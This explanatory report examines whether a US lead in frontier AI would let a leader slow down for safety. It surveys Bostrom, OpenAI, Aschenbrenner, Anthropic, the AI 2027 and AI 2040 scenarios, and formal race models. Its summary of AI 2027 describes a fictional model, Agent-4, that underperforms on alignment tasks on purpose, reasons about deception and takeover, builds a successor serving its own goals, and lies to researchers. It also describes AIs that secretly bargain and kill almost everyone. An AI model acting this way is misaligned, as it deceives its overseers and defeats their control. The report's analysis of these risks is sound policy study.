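# Whether a US lead in frontier AI lets the leader develop it safely

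## What is the argument that a lead makes AI development safer?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build the strongest of these models. Chinese companies are at least several months behind, according to estimates cited in *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer Anthropic. Many people who think this technology is dangerous still want the United States, or one careful company, to stay ahead. They reason that a developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down to make its systems safe, while one in a close race would risk being overtaken if it did.

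A lead here means the number of months the follower (the closest rival) would need to match what the leader has now. If a Chinese company would take eight months to build a model as good as today's best American one, the American lead is eight months. The leader spends, or "burns", its lead when it slows or pauses capabilities work to do safety work, letting the follower get closer.

### The steps of the argument

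Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, takes time, money and compute. So do testing the system and protecting it from theft. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. The safety tax is the total extra time, money and compute needed to build a system safely. A developer with a three-week lead over its rival can bear very little of this tax before it falls to second place, but one with a year's lead can bear a good deal more.

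The argument also depends on the beliefs that the follower will probably take less care and that the first developer to reach very advanced AI gains a great deal. If neither were true, losing the lead would not matter much. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements of the second belief, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. Each advance would then speed up the next, and even a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. The winner would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine also assumes the winner can control its own AI.

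Perhaps the clearest statement of the whole argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). In a tight race, Bostrom writes, a leading developer may be unable to pause without giving up its lead. The problem is worst if part of the safety mechanism depends on the details of the finished system, because nobody can then do that work in advance. Bostrom supposes that designing and testing such a mechanism takes six months after everything else works. A team that spends those six months may lose the lead to a less careful team. If enough competitors are close to the frontier, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without the safeguards.

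In Bostrom's second case, making a system safe reduces its performance. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a sizeable lead could use the slower system for a while, until it found better methods or secured an agreement that prevented the launch of faster, less desirable systems. Unlike a six-month delay, which shortens the lead by six months once, the slower system would keep shortening it for as long as it stayed slower.

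The argument establishes only that a developer with a lead *can* take more care. Whether it will is a separate matter.

### From *Superintelligence* to *Situational Awareness*

Bostrom (2014) had set out the main ideas three years earlier in *Superintelligence*. He argues that a race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the fear is mistaken. The Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they known that Germany was not close to building one. Bostrom therefore thinks it is good for a leader to know that it leads, because it then knows that it has some room for extra precautions. But a laggard that learns how far behind it is has a reason to cut its own precautions, and in the formal race models that Bostrom draws on, such knowledge is harmful on balance.

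The book also gives rough lengths for past leads. In six twentieth-century military and space technologies, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, the second superpower followed the first after about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. These were races to build physical things, often with help from espionage, so they are a loose guide to software.

Even a short lead can matter a great deal if progress accelerates. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the system itself contributes most of the effort of improving it. The project reaches strong superintelligence three months later, in month 12. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.) A follower six months behind reaches the crossover only in month 15, so the gap in capability becomes enormous even though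 the lead is still six months. On these numbers, the leader could pause for three months and still reach strong superintelligence just as the follower reached the crossover, provided the follower did not speed up during the pause.

OpenAI's Charter (2018) describes a worry that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A follower that drops out immediately extends the leader's lead. The commitment's weak point was that OpenAI itself would judge whether the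 other project deserved help, and the Charter left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a later statement of OpenAI's aims by its chief executive, sets out five principles but leaves out the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is looser than the earlier promise, and he specifies no trigger for it.

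Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the version of the argument that names the United States and China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that every month of lead will matter for safety. The leader might have to delay by six months in the middle of very rapid progress, or give a large fraction of its compute to alignment research. With a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead to do so. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner sees no margin for safety and expects the United States to race ahead out of fear of China. With a two-year lead, he thinks there would be time to deal with the dangers and to stabilise the world afterwards. A six-month delay would use up most or all of many leads between those two lengths.

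### Whose lead it is

Bostrom and the OpenAI Charter discuss projects, while Aschenbrenner discusses an alliance of democracies and its adversaries. The two cases are easy to confuse, and the difference between them is important.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American company is twelve months ahead of the best Chinese company but only two months ahead of its closest American rival. If the company pauses alone for three months, that rival passes it. The country could in principle use far more than two months of its twelve-month lead, but only if the government, or an agreement among the companies, slowed all the American developers at the same time. The leading American company's lead over its closest rival, American or foreign, can never be longer than the national lead and will often be shorter.

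Planners assume quite different amounts of time depending on whether the US government secures it or a leading company has to rely on its own position. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows one to three years in the first case and two to nine months in the second. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives a company one to twelve months before a trailing American or foreign developer overtakes it. These figures are planning assumptions, not evidence that leads of those lengths exist.

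### Three meanings of acting responsibly

People who say that a leader could "act responsibly" may have quite different conduct in mind.

Ordinary testing and security are the least demanding kind of safety work. A developer checks a model for dangerous abilities before release, fixes what it can, and guards the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A developer can do some of this even in a close race, but competition can reduce it too. Anthropic argues that a close race with China would press companies on both sides to release models without prudent checks and would make governments reluctant to regulate.

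A pause of months is much harder for a developer to accept than testing its models before release, because it has to stop or slow the work that keeps it ahead, at a time when that work may be going very well. Bostrom's six months of control work and Aschenbrenner's six-month delay are both pauses of this kind, and most of the case for wanting a lead depends on such pauses. A developer's record of pre-release testing is only weak evidence about whether it would accept one.

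The leader would also need to show restraint in using the power that a lead gives. Bostrom separates the control problem of building AI that does what its designers intend from the political problem of getting the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good. A long lead helps with the control problem but may well worsen the political one, because a developer with close rivals is less able to monopolise the benefits. OpenAI has acknowledged this danger for years. Its Charter pledges to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman promises to resist the technology's potential to consolidate power in a few hands.

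Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. In return, it would guarantee not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He trusts democracies more than the Chinese Communist Party because democracies have ways of correcting their errors. That is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it gives China little assurance, since a country left defenceless by superintelligence would depend on American goodwill to keep the guarantee.

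### Five conditions

The general argument that more time is better than less is hard to dispute. But a plan for safe AI that relies on a lead also needs five conditions to hold at once, and they are hardest to meet if the plan is to pause for months.

1. The lead exists, and the leader can measure it. A leader that does not know it is ahead will behave as though the race were close, as the Allies did. A leader that overestimates its lead may pause for months that it does not have. Bostrom noted in 2014 that lags between large software projects are hard to state crisply, because developers release software in instalments and competing systems often do different things.

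2. The lead lasts while the leader slows. The follower does not have to cover the same ground unaided. Bostrom describes imitation as a headwind for the leader, and observes that merely showing an invention to be possible encourages others to build it. A follower can steal model weights. It can practise distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or start from an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and change. Export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, work in the other direction. Bostrom also allows that a follower may fall so far behind that it can no longer absorb what the leader discovers, in which case the lead would hold up better.

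3. The lead is long enough for the safety work. Six months is an illustration in Bostrom's paper and in Aschenbrenner's essay, and neither derives it from an estimate of the work. The real figure could be much lower. Miles Brundage, whose comments on Bostrom's book appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post, suggested that safety and capability may support each other where AI has to work closely with people, or where customers reward careful companies. A close race would then do less harm. The figure could also be far higher than any lead. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives researchers almost no chance of making superintelligence safe with anything like present understanding, so that it does not matter who gets there first. The case for a lead is therefore strongest if alignment is of middling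 difficulty, too slow for a close race but quick enough to finish before the follower arrives.

4. The leader chooses to spend it. The months that would pay for safety work could also buy market share, military strength or a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of mere months could be decisive if progress is fast enough. If so, a leader has all the more reason to keep every month it has. The AI2040 document assumes that the developer in front will by default lean towards proceeding, and will accept a large risk of an AI takeover to improve its chances of winning.

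5. There is a safe way to go on once the leader has spent the lead. The follower is still coming, and it may not have done the same safety work. In a statement that Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, reproduces from Anthropic, the company expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and warns that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who the front-runner is. One way on is a verified agreement, a deal to limit AI development in which each side can check that the other complies. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful while the race is tight, and would offer China terms only once it was clear that the United States would win. But the United States would need a large remaining lead to make that clear, and every month it had already spent on safety work would have made the lead smaller. A plan of this kind needs enough time for the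 safety work and enough left over to bargain with.

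## Which safety plans depend on a lead, and how would they use it?

Some recent safety plans include a definite slowdown and state how many months of the lead it would use up. Others aim for as long a lead as possible and let whoever holds it decide whether and how to use it.

### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

In *2028*, the leader is a group of countries, the United States and its allies. Anthropic thinks they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if governments act soon. Governments would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off the American chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment, and curb distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have too little compute of their own to keep up, and that they have stayed close through these workarounds.

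Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its better models then help build their successors. This is a reason to expect a lead to last while the leader keeps going at full speed, but a weaker reason to expect it to survive a pause.

In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that go well beyond earlier ones, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this "breathing room" to set rules and norms for frontier AI and to strengthen their computer security before an adversary has the same tools. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. To create this kind of head start,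 the company only has to hold back general release while defenders use the model, and research can continue.

Anthropic also argues that a neck-and-neck race would discourage testing and regulation. The evidence it gives alongside this argument is about the follower, China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by an American government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures support the belief that the follower takes less care, but they do not show that a close race makes the leader careless, which Anthropic supports only with reasoning.

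The same reasoning should apply between American companies. In the favourable scenario, the developers at the frontier are few and all American. A two-year lead over China would leave the race among them as close as before, and Anthropic proposes nothing to ease it. Its three policy recommendations concern chips, distillation and the export of American AI, and none includes a safety requirement for American developers.

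The paper also does not discuss slowing or pausing. In the favourable scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that nobody is giving up much of it. A leader could in principle slow a little and still pull away from a rival that was short of chips, but Anthropic does not argue this. In the statement that Akash reproduces, the company expected to slow if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A long lead over China would not meet that condition if American rivals did not slow too.

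The plan also has no end point. Anthropic expects the competition to continue, and warns that calling it a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. So *2028* is mainly a plan for getting a lead, and a government that followed it could end up two years ahead without having decided how to use that time.

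### *AI 2027*: a lead of two months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the American research non-profit AI Futures Project, describes a slowdown in much more detail. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month until the company builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a forecast and recommend neither of its two endings. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

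OpenBrain starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals. In mid-2026 it is about six months ahead of DeepCent, an invented Chinese company. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its intelligence service has had access to OpenBrain for years. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. They copy the weights in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours.

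DeepCent has only about half of OpenBrain's compute and works at about half the pace, so the theft does not let it catch up. But together with other stolen secrets, the theft cuts the gap from six months to two by August. By then each company's models are speeding up its research, 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that examine its internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and takeover. The researchers want to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older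 model. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes on what to do, and the story splits into two branches depending on the result.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. By November DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, further than at the time of the vote, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leadership asks the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. The American and Chinese AI systems eventually make a bargain, and in 2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone. This is fiction and proves nothing about real governments, but it describes a plausible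 difficulty, which is that the leader is least willing to stop when the follower is most willing.

The other ending begins with a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and catches the copies telling contradictory lies. It shuts the model down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 is still misaligned but cannot plot without somebody noticing. It is also much less useful, speeding up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. This is close to Bostrom's case of a safe system that performs worse.

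In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned. According to a note by Kokotajlo and colleagues, it is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The safety work has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, which is longer than its two-month lead. DeepCent had already caught up in December.

OpenBrain's two-month lead allows the slowdown to begin, but extra compute, arranged by the government, makes up for the months it loses. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on China, slow DeepCent by about 25% and later by 40%. By February OpenBrain's newest model multiplies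 research speed by 200, while DeepCent's multiplies it by 150.

A good deal else has to go right:

- Somebody has to catch the model. The authors think it very plausible that nobody would.
- The heads of the trailing companies have to accept the merger. In the story they do not sue, and they receive places in the new leadership.
- Alignment has to yield to a few months of work. AI systems do most of the intellectual labour, which the authors think would otherwise take hundreds of top researchers many years.
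- China must not go to war to stop the United States from pulling away, although its leaders consider it.

Even then, OpenBrain never has time to spare. When it reaches superintelligence in April 2028, some of its alignment researchers beg for a longer delay, but OpenBrain doesn't grant one because DeepCent is close behind.

Peace comes in July through a deal that no planner could count on. DeepCent's model is also misaligned, and it secretly betrays China to the American AI in return for a share of space's resources. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the small committee in charge of the American AI ever gives up its power. They admit that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They first wrote the race ending they thought most plausible, then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point.

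They nevertheless think many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like the slowdown ending. They report, based on private conversations, that most staff at frontier companies do not expect to need to slow down at all.

OpenBrain's lead over other American companies may also be unrealistically large in the original story. The AI Futures Project wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), after several companies had come to look like contenders for first place. In it, two American rivals enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. With a gap that small, the government would have to merge or restrain the companies before the slowdown began, whereas in the original story the merger comes a month afterwards.

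### Plans led by a government or a company

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also briefly sketches other plans the United States might follow instead, two of which would use up a lead.

The group's labels for these plans have changed. Marsh (2025), in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, uses "Plan B" and "burn the lead" for a plan in which the US government builds a lead and sabotages Chinese projects. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the later document, still lists sabotage as Plan B but renames it "Fight China". "Burn the lead" is now Plan C, in which the leading company uses up part of its own lead. Comparing the plans by letter or name would mix them up.

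In the government-led plan, as Marsh describes it, the United States builds a lead of at least a year. It develops AI systems that are as capable as possible while still controllable, then uses the lead to have them do alignment research. It works with the AI projects that are willing to cooperate and sabotages the rest. Sabotage lengthens the lead. Suppose a rival needs 12 months to match what the leader has now. If cyberattacks cut the rival's speed by 40%, as they eventually do in *AI 2027*, it needs 20 months. The leader can then go eight more months without advancing its capabilities before the rival catches up, provided the attacks keep working and the rival does not retaliate effectively.

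In the *AI 2040* version, which Hamamoto summarises, the President merges the main American projects into one and ultimately controls it. Countries that join an American-led coalition get access to frontier AI, and those that refuse become adversaries. Other governments ask how they can check that the United States is keeping its own rules, but they get no good answer because it won't allow foreign inspectors into its data centres. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the President must choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

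The company-led plan involves much less government. In Marsh's description, one or more companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment gather as much compute and influence as they can to have time for safety work later. They race at first and slow down near the end. As noted earlier, Greenblatt estimated two to nine months for a company in this position.

*AI 2040* also has an intermediate plan, in which the United States uses domestic regulation and measures such as export controls, but not sabotage. Regulation could slow all the American developers together, so that the country could use up some of its lead over China.

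In the unrestrained race, nobody uses up the lead to make AI safer. Marsh imagines a leading company where only a handful of employees are concerned about alignment. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, assumes that the companies would put at least 1% of their resources into safety.

Lifland has estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. The second column below gives the time between AI that can automate coding and AI capable of taking over from humans. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. All the figures come from Hamamoto's guide.

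| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Government-led, with sabotage | about 2 years with cyberattacks alone, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation, no sabotage | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Company spends part of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
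| Unrestrained race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

These are one forecaster's judgments. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that an agreement is substantially better than the plans that rely on a lead or a race.

In the table, a company that spends part of its lead lengthens the transition by only about a tenth of a year, or five weeks, yet Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover rises from 25% to 40%. Five weeks can hardly account for all of that increase. Much of it presumably comes from having a leader that cares about alignment and gives it more compute and attention throughout. If so, the estimates are clearer evidence for the value of a careful leader than for the value of a long lead.

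### Why the authors prefer an agreement

The simplest reason is that an agreement gives more time. Lifland estimates that the dangerous transition would last about six years under an agreement, at least twice as long as under any plan based on a lead. In *AI 2040*, the American government considers a unilateral slowdown too risky because its analysts insist that China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage, as the writer Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

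Marsh puts more weight on how a government-led race would end, and sees four possibilities. The United States could build and use a decisive strategic advantage while keeping its AI under human control. It could gain that advantage sooner by handing control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal later, when the stakes would be higher and verification would be harder because each side would have spent years producing chips in an adversarial environment. Marsh argues that if the likely good ending is a deal, it is better to seek one before the race than after it.

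A government-led plan also concentrates power. Leaders could claim that strategy required them to keep the best models to themselves, and that transparency would slow the country down. *AI 2040* adds that politicians could easily adopt the sabotage and leave out the slowdown. That would add earlier escalation and more concentrated power to the dangers of the unrestrained race. The objection is serious because sabotage gives a government an immediate advantage over its rival, while the slowdown that is supposed to follow gives that advantage away.

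Marsh considers the company-led plan even worse. Marsh thinks it extremely likely that, without government oversight, at least one developer would rush towards misaligned superintelligence. The danger of war with China might be no smaller.

A country can start building a lead on its own, whereas an agreement needs China's consent, and the paper itself puts the chance of one at 15% at most. A stronger American position might also give China more reason to negotiate, as Marsh accepts, but it could make the United States less interested in a deal. Marsh is therefore unsure whether export controls, which are central to Anthropic's plan, do good or harm.

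The comparison is also somewhat uneven. The agreement has a year-by-year scenario and many supplements supporting it. In a discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author explained that the sketches of the alternatives were less detailed and trailed off without a definite outcome. A supporter of the government-led plan could fairly reply that the authors did not try as hard to find a good ending for it, but the supporter would still need to describe one.

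### How the plans meet the five conditions

In the table below, "argued" means that the paper gives reasons to expect the condition to hold, and "assumed" means that the plan needs the condition but the paper gives no reasons to expect it. The unrestrained race has no column because its leader never uses the lead for safety. None of the papers argues for the third condition, that the lead is long enough, or the fourth, that the leader chooses to use it for safety. In *AI 2027*, the same committee votes opposite ways in the two endings on the same evidence.

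| Condition | Anthropic, *2028* | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Government-led plan with sabotage | Company-led plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead exists and the leader can measure it | Argued: 12–24 months is possible with tighter controls. Little on measurement | Assumed: two months | Assumed: the government can build a lead of at least a year | Assumed: two to nine months in Greenblatt's version |
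| The lead lasts while the leader slows | Not addressed | Fails: DeepCent draws level, and OpenBrain needs more compute and cyberattacks to recover | Argued: sabotage holds the rival back | Assumed |
| The lead is long enough for the safety work | Not addressed | Assumed: the work takes longer than the lead, but succeeds | Assumed: AI systems do much of the research | Assumed |
| The leader chooses to spend it | Assumed: with less pressure, developers take more care | Assumed: the committee votes 6–4 to slow down | Assumed: the authors fear sabotage without a slowdown | Assumed: the company cares enough about alignment |
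| There is a safe way to go on afterwards | Argued in part: a large lead helps talks with China | Assumed: China's own AI makes a secret deal | Doubtful: Marsh finds no good exit | Left open |

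## What do models of AI races say about a leader's incentive to take care?

Economists, philosophers and political scientists have used mathematical models to study the fourth condition, that the leader chooses to use its lead for safety. A modeller gives two or more competitors a few options, assigns a payoff to each outcome, and looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. Hardly any of the numbers come from data, so the models cannot predict what a real leader will do. They can help identify the circumstances that would make a leader careful, and the length of the lead is only one of these.

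### How much safety a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set up the model from which much of the later work starts. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has three characteristics:

- Capability is how good the team is at building AI.
- The safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
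- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's expected payoff is its own s. A loser's expected payoff is (1 − e) times the winner's s, where e is the level of enmity, because a loser with low enmity still benefits when the winner's AI works. If there is a disaster, every team gets zero.

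Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level slightly below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. So the follower lets the leader win as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which is the same as s ≤ D/e.

If the leader chooses a safety level above D/e, the follower gains by choosing a lower one. The leader then has to cut its own precautions to stay in front, and both keep cutting until s falls to D/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the rule Armstrong and colleagues give is that the leader ends at D/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

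If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%, the same effect as doubling the lead. With enmity at 0.5, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, but it has no reason to, because winning that way is worth just under 0.3 and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

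Going from no safety to complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so the lead, D, is best read as a fraction of the time complete safety would take. If complete safety took ten months, a three-month lead would be a D of 0.3. At maximum enmity, the leader spends its whole three-month lead on safety. With enmity at 0.5, it can spend six months and still finish first, because the follower also spends three months on precautions. How long a leader can spend on safety without losing the race therefore depends on how much risk the follower is willing to take, as well as on how far behind the follower is.

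Policy can also change enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half the prize, and the developers regard the causes that receive it as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety level to 0.48. The promise has to bind the winner, who by then may be powerful enough to break it.

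### When knowing the rival's position is dangerous

Bostrom's view that knowledge of the gap is harmful on balance, mentioned earlier, rests on this model. Take two teams with enmity at 1, each with a capability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
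| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability gains little from cutting corners, because it would give up some safety for certain in return for a slightly better chance of winning. When capabilities are public, three quarters of pairs are within one point of each other, and in all of those the leader cuts its precautions. The remaining leaders learn that their lead is large enough for complete safety, but they would have chosen that without the information.

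That result depends on the model's assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race for a dangerous military technology and finds that public information is usually less risky than private information. States that learn about each other compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut safety drastically if they discover a narrow one. A good measurement of the American lead would therefore probably make the leader more careful if the lead proved long and less careful if it proved short.

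### The leader that pauses while the follower races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing here means slowing down, so a state that pauses can still win. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses has no chance of causing one.

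Four quantities decide what each state does:

- the capability gap between the leader and the follower
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder for the stronger state to be sure of winning.

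These determine which of four "worlds" the two states are in. In Preemption, both race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so they may both pause or both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Subversion is the case that matters most to a plan based on a lead. In an example using the formulas in the paper's appendix, the gap is 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner's advantage is 1.

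If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2/0.1)), or 88%. (In this formula and the rest of this section, e is the constant 2.718, not enmity.) If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's odds improve by a factor of e^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, and the leader's chance of winning drops to 62%.

The leader will still pause against a racing follower if the cost of losing control is at least

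(0.85/0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) × 0.119 − 1 = 1.35,

where 0.119 is the follower's chance of winning when both behave alike. The follower will pause alongside a pausing leader only if the cost is at least

(1/0.15) × (1 − e^−1.5) × 0.881 − 1 = 3.56.

When the cost is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower does not. At a cost of 2, for example, the leader expects 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, while the follower expects 0.12 from pausing and 0.21 from racing. The leader is likely to win either way, so most of the danger in a race comes from its own system, and it can remove that danger by pausing. The follower will probably lose if it pauses, so it has less to lose by taking the risk.

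Even so, everyone gains something from the leader's pause, because the chance of catastrophe falls from 15%, when both sides race, to just under 6%. But the leader's chance of losing the race rises from 12% to 38%, and a government would have to accept that risk openly.

Changing the gap gives a less obvious result. The next table compares a race between two equal states with one in which the leader is 0.2 ahead, keeping everything else the same.

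| Cost of losing control | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the harm from losing control is set at 5, a lead helps, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. When the harm is set at 2, a lead rules out a mutual pause that would have been possible between equal states. A lead makes the leader easier to restrain but the follower harder, so whether it helps overall depends on how much both of them fear losing control.

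Pausing is rational in more cases when uncertainty about the technology is greater or the winner's advantage is smaller. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see the harm from losing control as large, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This is indirect evidence at best, since none of it shows that a government's estimate of that harm is nearer to 5 than to 1.

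### Racing ahead and then waiting

The two states in that model choose only once, but a real leader could pause, watch the follower, and start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this in a model of two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from zero to a maximum. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In this model of a race between two firms, a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate. Firms can increase their capability faster than that. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a hazard (a chance per unit of time) of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The follower's capability does not add to the hazard. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

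In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing equilibrium", the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance with it.

The leader may therefore deliberately exceed the safety threshold because the extra capability is profitable. Even if it then pauses, its model remains hazardous until safety research catches up. If the threshold is very far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it never pauses.

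Whether pacing can last depends on how large the hazard is relative to the profit from speed. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's, and the threshold moves at half the maximum speed.

- If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in profit growth. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth the danger to both, and pacing cannot last.
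- A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 in profit growth. When the hazard is above 1, a leader would rather keep to the threshold for a time even if the follower never slows, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and expectations decide which one the firms get.

(When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant, which they call the effective hazard.)

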